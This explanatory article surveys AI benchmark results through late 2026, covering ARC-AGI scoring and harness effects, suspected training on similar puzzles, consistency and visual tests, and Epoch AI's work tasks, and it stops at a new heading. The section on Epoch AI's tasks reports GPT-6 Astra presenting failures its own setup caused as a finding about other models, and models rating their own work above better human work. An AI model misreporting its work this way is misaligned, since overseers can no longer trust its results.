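ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set. It reserves a fully private set for a competition in which entries run without access to outside servers. The semi-private questions pass through the developers' servers, so ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some questions may leak anyway. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules required keeping the data. ARC Prize later published scores for the model.

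Private tests are stronger evidence than the Pokémon streams for two reasons. First, no model can have read about an unpublished puzzle, whereas Claude knew the order of the gym leaders before it started playing. Second, a test score averages many separate puzzles, while a stream is one long run in which overlooking a single key card can delay progress by weeks.

Keeping test questions private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, the paper cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which referred to green as "3" and magenta as "6". Those are ARC-AGI's colour codes, but the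 prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. The model had evidently been trained on many ARC puzzles, though not necessarily on the private ones.

### The first two tests

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until models began to reason at length before answering. The best language models took four years to go from 0% (GPT-3 in 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o in 2024), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

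ARC Prize released the second test in March 2025, when reasoning models scored only in single digits on it, as ARC Prize (2025) reported.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% to 87.5% | | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | | 24% | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
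| December 2025 | Poetiq | | 54% | $30 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | | 84.6% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | 85% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 92% | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | |

The figures for late 2025 come from ARC Prize's review of that year's competition, and the figures from July 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The February and April scores come from two secondary compilations, by IntuitionLabs and AI Stats.

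Costs fell as scores rose. Poetiq, which adds its own harness to another company's model, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. Six months later, Opus 4.8 at low effort scored 62.2% at $1.68 a puzzle with no special harness, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the easier ARC-AGI-1, raising Opus 4.8's effort from "high" to "max" added only half a point to its score and more than doubled the cost, from $1.04 to $2.33 a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes Opus 5 as slightly more expensive than earlier leaders with similar scores.

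AI has clearly caught up with people on ARC-AGI-1, but whether it has on ARC-AGI-2 is disputed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. The o3 preview's lower score closed 76% of the gap between GPT-4o's 5% and the human score of 98%, and Opus 5 closed 99.5% of it. Nine later entries in ARC Prize's results have the same score, 98.5%, so the last few points may reflect faulty or ambiguous puzzles.

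ARC Prize lists humans at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but this means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53% would be a fairer figure. Poetiq reached that figure nine months after the test came out, but even GPT-6.2 has not reached 100%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026 and replaced the still grids with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a small picture in the corner.

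The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic action. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. The game waits for each move, so slow reasoning is not penalized. ARC Prize published only 25 of the games and gave the others different mechanics to make training on lookalike games less useful. Half of the remaining 110 are semi-private and half are fully private.

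The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among people who completed the level. The formula printed in the paper would allow a maximum of about 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15. Levels that the model doesn't complete score 0. The game score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

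game score = min(completed weight / total weight, sum of (weight × level score) / total weight)

The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game, with the human number of actions on level 1, twice as many on level 2 and four times as many on level 3. The level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and the game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 0.11

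A model that gets more than halfway through the levels can score just 11%, and one that completes them all but takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%. Because the scoring formula squares efficiency, a model that becomes moderately more efficient can score much higher.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100% and the leading AI models at 0.26%. The human figure is again easy to misread, because ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that, among the 25 public games, all ten testers finished one but only 2 of 12 finished another. Altogether, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

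The forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get a striking result. That is too harsh, since a score below 1% is terrible even compared with the average tester's 50%. But a model scoring 100% would do better than nearly everyone who took part.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

The table follows the semi-private score in what ARC Prize now calls its standard harness.

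| Date (2026) | Model | Score | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (recalculated in April) | Original |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Original |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Revised |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Revised |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Revised |

In April, ARC Prize changed the human reference for each level from the second-best player to the median one and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize recalculated the launch scores, so these changes matter little for the trend.

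The second change, in June, is harder to correct for. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Claude used this to leave itself notes, but GPT and Gemini often replied with only a move and so remembered little of what they had worked out. The revised prompt explicitly invites models to pass on information. ARC Prize did not rerun the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. GPT-5.5's score is therefore partly a result of its not leaving notes that the original prompt allowed but did not explicitly ask for, and the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol reflects both a better model and a clearer prompt.

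The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months is a cleaner comparison because all three models had the revised prompt. It is still imperfect, since ARC Prize runs each test only once and had time to run Opus 5 only at high effort. Its policy also limits a run to $10,000, but Astra's cost $26,098, so Astra may have finished games that the limit would have cut short. None of these limitations comes close to explaining an eightfold increase.

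Other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4% in September, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. These figures aren't a continuation of the table above. The list gives one score per model and has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it apparently shows the better result from two different harnesses.

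Models that did well on the static puzzles didn't always do well on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. The harness may explain some of the difference, but ARC-AGI-3 measures something the earlier tests didn't.

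### Two harnesses for one model

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, did badly at simple puzzle games. It found two causes in the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and any short notes in the replies, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens, but games can last hundreds of moves.

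OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

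OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize largely accepted the argument. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but considers harnesses built for the benchmark off limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as accepting "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, as long as they report the settings and costs.

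When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the setup with these features the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
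| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Once Astra could keep its reasoning, it got almost everything right that it had still got wrong in the standard harness. It did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Astra could therefore discover the rules of these games and plan, and its remaining failures came mostly from losing what it had worked out.

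This may also explain why Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low". Without private reasoning, a model probably does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model thinks in private and the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, though, so chance could also have played a part.

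The better model and the better harness both made a large difference, so memory was only part of the problem for earlier models. With the same two settings, Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games. In the standard harness, where neither model could keep its private reasoning, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol.

The standard harness score shows how models compare when they all have the same bare interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter score shows what a customer can get from the model with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter is also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Its main drawback is that outsiders can't read the reasoning it carries forward.

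Many people mistakenly compared a score from one harness with a score from the other. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Some harnesses are designed for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses add human strategies that don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Retained reasoning, by contrast, contains no strategy for any game, and it worked across nearly the whole semi-private set.

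### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. It had expected the efficiency gap between people and AI to persist.

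This comparison is demanding because the median covers only people who completed the level. But it counts only moves, not thinking. Astra could reason between moves without a time limit, while testers had about 20 minutes per game and a $5 bonus for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to hurry. Astra learned more from each move, but not necessarily with less effort.

People were much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Testers earned $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, a fairer comparison is the cost of a finished game:

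12.78 / 0.42 + 5 ≈ $35

By this measure, Astra cost roughly ten times as much as a person, assuming that people do about equally well on the semi-private games.

### What went wrong in spring, and what changed

The replays show more about the failures than the scores do. In spring 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning is normally hidden, so its replays came from a special mode that prompted it to explain itself.

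The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did without working out what the key was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth step that one key rotated the container and another applied paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the picture, and scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one as *Breakout*, the arcade game with a ball and bricks, when it was about matching keys. In other replays, models referred to *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*, then wasted moves testing those games' rules.

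Winning a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, Opus 4.7 kept the same theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness, often mentioning the right idea among many others but not committing to it.

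Later models gradually lost these habits. In June, Opus 4.8 worked out by the fifth frame of one game that two objects moved as mirror images, and it cleared the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 had taken 136 and never stated the rule. But Opus 4.8 took about 490 actions on one later level of another game, trying five theories that contradicted one another. In July, Opus 5 began to write the rules of reflection as equations.

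By September, Astra kept notes in its own compact notation. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player is carrying. Others list the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend or retract them. In such notes, the model turns a local observation into a rule it can use for planning, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rarely did.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened, a direct way to avoid clinging to a false theory. The human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't comparable with theirs. ARC Prize chose these examples because they were interesting, and it hasn't published a similar analysis of the games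 that Astra lost in the standard harness.

### Training for the test

Opus 5 was the first model to make people ask whether its developer had prepared for ARC-AGI-3. It scored almost four times the previous record, and Anthropic finished the model after the benchmark's format had become public. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls training on similar puzzles plausible but reports no sign that the company trained on the actual games.

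The best outside check is Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one odd game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

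In its testing policy, ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of leaks or overfitting, but the gap is hard to interpret. Early models did better on the public games. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, while Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. The paper describes the public games as easier. In the current policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher, but doesn't explain the change. Semi-private scores could be higher because questions leaked, or because even strong models fail a few of the public games. The fully private games would be a better check, but ARC Prize can't send them to a commercial model without exposing them.

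ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress and a step change in ability, but not proof of artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games are small, always respond to a move in the same way and have a fixed goal, unlike most problems outside a test. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

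## What the strongest models still get wrong

By the autumn of 2026, leading models had finished long Pokémon games, rarely abandoned their simulated vending machines and could solve nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. To find the remaining mistakes, Google DeepMind then put together questions that most people find easy and checked whether models got them right every time, while Epoch AI gave models samples of its own office work.

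### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The Google researchers started with widely shared social-media posts of new models making elementary mistakes. They used these and similar material to build 500 trial questions and sorted them under 23 skills, such as simple arithmetic or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. A question had to be easy to explain and answerable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get the question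 wrong at least once in four tries.

The finished exam covers 20 of the skills. It has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Google has published about a fifth of them.

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a family | 100% |
| Right every time in a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

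GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models were far less consistent. The gap between the last two rows of the table ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

### Random slips or particular questions

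The fall from about 97% to 86% might look like ordinary bad luck. If a model is right with probability p on every try and its mistakes are random, it gets n answers in a row right with probability pⁿ. For five answers at 97%, this gives

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.86

which matches the average in the exam. But each family gives a model more than five chances to fail. It apparently has to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which makes 16 answers.

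A rule that required only four right answers per family couldn't produce the published scores. Even if every mistake fell in a different family, a model that is right 96% of the time would have mistakes in at most 4 × 4% = 16% of families. It would therefore score at least 84%, but the lowest score among the top five was 80.5%.

| Single-try score | Five right in a row | Sixteen right in a row |
|---|---|---|
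| 96% | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 97% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get through only 61% of families without an error, and one that is right 98% of the time would get through only 72%. All five actual scores are above 72%, so the models' mistakes must be concentrated in particular families.

With 16 answers for each of the 136 families, a model that scores 97% gets about 65 of 2,176 answers wrong. If these mistakes were spread randomly across families, they would affect about 52 of them. At the average consistency score of 85.8%, they affect only about 19, with three or four mistakes in each.

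These figures could mean that a model is unreliable across the whole family and gets about a fifth of its answers wrong, or that it handles three of the variations well and nearly always fails the fourth. For example, 16 questions that a model always gets wrong, each in a different family, would give a consistency score of 88%. Asking an unreliable model several times and taking its most common answer would remove many of its mistakes, but it wouldn't help with a question that the model always gets wrong. Each of the top five models gave at least one right answer in every family, so none of them is completely unable to solve a whole family.

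The way Google chose the questions makes it wrong to apply the 86% to easy questions in general. The filter was fairly loose, though. Suppose that each of the five models gets a certain question wrong 2% of the time. They answer it 20 times between them, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

and a third of such questions would pass the filter through bad luck alone. The exam therefore probably contains a mixture of real weak spots and questions that a model happened to miss once.

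Using a perfect score as the human reference may also overstate how well people would do. Most people can complete the exam's tasks, but someone who counts mugs in 16 pictures may well miscount one. A fair comparison would have people answer all the variations repeatedly too.

### Mistakes with pictures

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning effort reduced mistakes much less on visual questions than on text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture, because careful reasoning about a wrong colour still leads to a wrong answer. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions include pictures, so it doesn't measure how much harder pictures are.

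Text questions designed to trip up models have become less effective. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The test's website used to say that they outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but that sentence is now crossed out.

After using Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Google's exam shows that simple errors still occur. But the rate was 3% even on questions chosen partly because models had failed them, so a person using the model for ordinary work might seldom notice an error.

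Other tests show much larger visual weaknesses. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test of 85 questions, five for each of 17 kinds of task. Many involve scanning a whole picture, for example to count separate regions or find shapes that occur only once. In July, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 questions right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got 3 right (3.5%), although the models ran at their highest effort settings.

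The same test included three successive Claude models. On four of the counting tasks, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each got 1 of 20 questions right and Fable 5 got 2, while people averaged 18.7. But the three models came out within two months of one another, which left little time for improvement, and with so few questions one lucky guess changes a score noticeably. The six models tested also mostly got different questions right, as one would expect if some of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Models from late 2026 might do far better, as they did on ARC Prize's games.

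*HumanSightBench* (2026) has a larger set of 2,876 questions, on tasks from reading text in images to tracking objects. The questions were chosen to be ones that ordinary people can reliably answer, but that nobody could answer from the wording or general knowledge alone. The models still showed consistent weaknesses, so Google's visual errors are less likely to be merely the result of searching for failures.

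Stronger models do seem to see more consistently, even if asking the same model to reason longer does little. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) measures how well models get the essential facts of an image right and how well they avoid mistakes about small details. The two were almost perfectly correlated across models (R² of about 0.98), and stronger models were better at getting all the essential facts right together. In Google's exam, too, the leading models had the smallest gap in consistency.

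### Floor plans from photographs

AI agents overcame one spatial weakness during 2026. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. The agent does this for 50 apartments and can carry its notes from one to the next. A program treats each plan as a network of connected rooms and compares it with the real one, checking which rooms connect, how many rooms and doors there are, and a few similar properties. A score of 0 means the plan is no better than a random one, and 1 means it is perfect. People scored about 0.59 on some of the apartments.

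On the first version of the test, most models did no better than random. On the second, LLM Stats' *Blueprint-Bench 2* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.336. LLM Reference's *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives GPT-5.5 0.362 and Claude Fable 5 0.386, both from Anthropic's launch figures of June 2026. Measured from the random baseline, Fable 5 had closed

0.386 / 0.59 ≈ 0.65

of the gap to people. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly passed the human baseline in November, so the rest of the gap closed in a little over five months.

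The floor-plan result is better evidence of spatial ability than a score for reading a single image, because the agents had to combine information from many pictures, much as Claude had to connect separate screens of a cave in Pokémon. But the scoring is lenient. A mirror image of the right plan gets full marks, so a model could confuse left and right throughout an apartment without losing points. Plans also get partial credit, whereas a single mistake in Google's exam loses the credit for a whole family of questions. A model can therefore beat people at floor plans on average and still misread some of the photographs.

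### A job at Epoch AI

Pictures and puzzles are at best small parts of a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed a more direct test, which is to give AI tasks that people regularly do at work and repeat the test as models improve. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

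In October, Epoch AI published a larger version with six models and 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the five kinds of work:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- planning research

Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

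In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round with six models, including the newest. None met the employee standard on any task.

| Round | Anthropic's best model | OpenAI's best model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Fable 5.2 closed about half of the gap that Fable 5.1 had left:

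(82 − 65) / (100 − 65) ≈ 0.49

Their releases were ten weeks apart, and OpenAI's models made no progress on average over a similar period. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index evidently doesn't capture something that matters in this work.

An average of 82% and a complete lack of finished tasks may seem hard to reconcile, but a task succeeds only if the model meets every requirement. Suppose that a task has ten requirements and that the model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others. It then meets all ten with a probability of

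0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

so it would finish only one or two tasks out of 11, and finishing none wouldn't be surprising. As with Google's exam, a high average can hide the fact that something goes wrong in most tasks.

Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the job is automated, because the requirements models meet tend to be the easier ones. In research planning, for example, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

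### What went wrong, and what went well

GPT-6 Astra made the most revealing mistake in the October round. While running a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

When designing a graphic, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but made the chart hard to read by putting too much information in it. A human designer's version was clean and simple. In research tasks in the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them poor at correcting their own output.

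The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, but not as well as an employee. Fable 5.1 was already good enough at basic charts for Epoch AI to partly automate making them, and it usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

The scores don't include that success because Epoch AI removed the chart task from the test. That makes sense for a test meant to track what models still can't do, but it makes AI look worse than it is when no model meets the standard on any task. If Epoch AI drops each task once a model can do it, the test will only ever contain tasks that no earlier model could finish. A record of the removed tasks would be a better measure of progress.

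Eleven tasks from one small research organisation are also weak evidence about jobs in general. Epoch AI's work is unusually technical, which may suit models, but it depends heavily on judging what is new or important, which may be harder for them. People graded the work by hand, so the results partly depend on their taste, especially for graphics and research ideas. Allowing only one attempt is also strict, because a new employee could ask questions and revise a draft after comments, and many human drafts would fail without revision. A second round with feedback would show whether models can fix these faults.

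Models scored even lower on a broader benchmark, described in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12% at the start of November. According to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), 14 data companies supplied the 206 tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month despite being poor at software engineering. The 12% isn't comparable with the 82% on Epoch AI's tasks, because the GDPx tasks were chosen to be at the limit of what models can do, while Epoch AI mostly used routine work.

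### The same faults as in the games and shops?

Several of the faults at Epoch AI resemble earlier ones. In the first vending simulations, models mistook their own badly timed restocking for a failure of the business. GPT-6 Astra similarly attributed a problem it had caused in its experiment to the outside world. It presented this calmly as a research finding, which makes the mistake harder to notice than an earlier model's email to the FBI.

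Opus 4.7 also relied on a first attempt in ARC Prize's games, where it kept a mistaken theory because it had won a level with it. In Pokémon, Opus 4.6 noticed that a floor tile looked different but dismissed it as decoration. Later models made a similar mistake at Epoch AI, where they had the right data but missed what was important in it. In Anthropic's office shop, the AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was a weak check on the agent running the shop because both used the same model. A model that rates its own work above better human work would also be a weak check on itself.

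Such mistakes are easier to notice and fix in games than in research. If a player pushes a boulder to the wrong place in Victory Road, the barrier stays closed, and the player can try again. A flawed experiment still produces a table of results, and nothing in the task shows that the table is misleading, so the model has to check it without being prompted. This may explain why models can now finish long games but still submit flawed research.

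Some old faults seem to have faded. Epoch AI doesn't describe models forgetting what they were doing, going in circles for days or no longer using their tools, which were the main problems in early Pokémon and vending runs. But its tasks are much shorter than a simulated year or a whole Pokémon game, so models have fewer chances to lose track. The tasks also can't reveal the shops' worst problem, customers talking the agent into giving things away, because nobody was trying to trick the models.

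The strongest models also still lose at games when the difficulty is high enough. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, the player builds a deck of cards, and the success of a run depends on a long series of choices. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models at first had trouble winning at all, but within six months they won more than nine in ten runs at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

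| Hardest difficulty | Best model | Top human players (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire* | GPT-6.1 Sol: 20% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | GPT-6 Astra: 35% | About 95% |

Models know a lot about the original game, which is almost ten years old, but the sequel came out only in 2026. Astra's 35% on the sequel suggests that its skill doesn't come only from what it has read, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. The human percentages come from the best players of a difficult game, which is a much more demanding comparison than in most of the earlier tests, such as *Pokémon Red*, which ordinary players finish.

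## What people predicted before the results came in

Once a result is known, either view of the failures can explain it. Forecasts recorded in advance are a fairer test, although there are few of them for these tasks. When a forecast gives a probability, the Brier score measures how good it was:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. Forecasts without a probability can only be marked right, too fast or too slow.

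### When Claude would win

Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025, soon after the stream began. In an early snapshot, with five forecasters, the median was 13 July 2025, and the middle half of the probability ran from 12 June to 4 September. The forecasters gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would not win by the end of the year. In a later snapshot, with eight forecasters, the estimate had moved past 31 December 2025. Claude won in May 2026, about fourteen months after the question opened, rather than the four months implied by the early median.

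The forecasters were not fully independent, because one of them had regularly told the others how he thought Claude was doing. He later took some of the blame for the group's errors. Their forecasts were more accurate for AI in general than for Claude, since Gemini and GPT-5 had both finished a Pokémon game by August 2025, though with more help than Claude had.

Metaculus opened a new question for 2026, and from February its forecasters mostly expected Claude to beat Pokémon in May or June. They were right, but this was much easier to predict than the earlier question. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the last cave by early February, and the forecasters had seen how long Claude could stay stuck.

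In early 2025, the market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* on the play-money site Manifold stood at 44% and then 41%, with a handful of traders. According to its description, Gemini and other models had struggled with navigation, and only Claude had made significant progress. The market resolved to "yes" on 12 June 2025, eleven months before Claude's win.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, published ten predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness gave. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog, counted this as achieved. Claude Fable 5's run of *FireRed* is better evidence for that than Opus 4.7's run of *Red*. Fable 5 took about 50 hours, while an average player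 takes about 30. Opus 4.7 took about 325 hours to finish, and few ten-year-olds would need that long.

Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*. Her August post describes this standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra still won far less often than the best people, which suggests that she was right to doubt it, although a player with 50 hours of practice would probably also win less often than the best people.

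### Doubts about the grid puzzles

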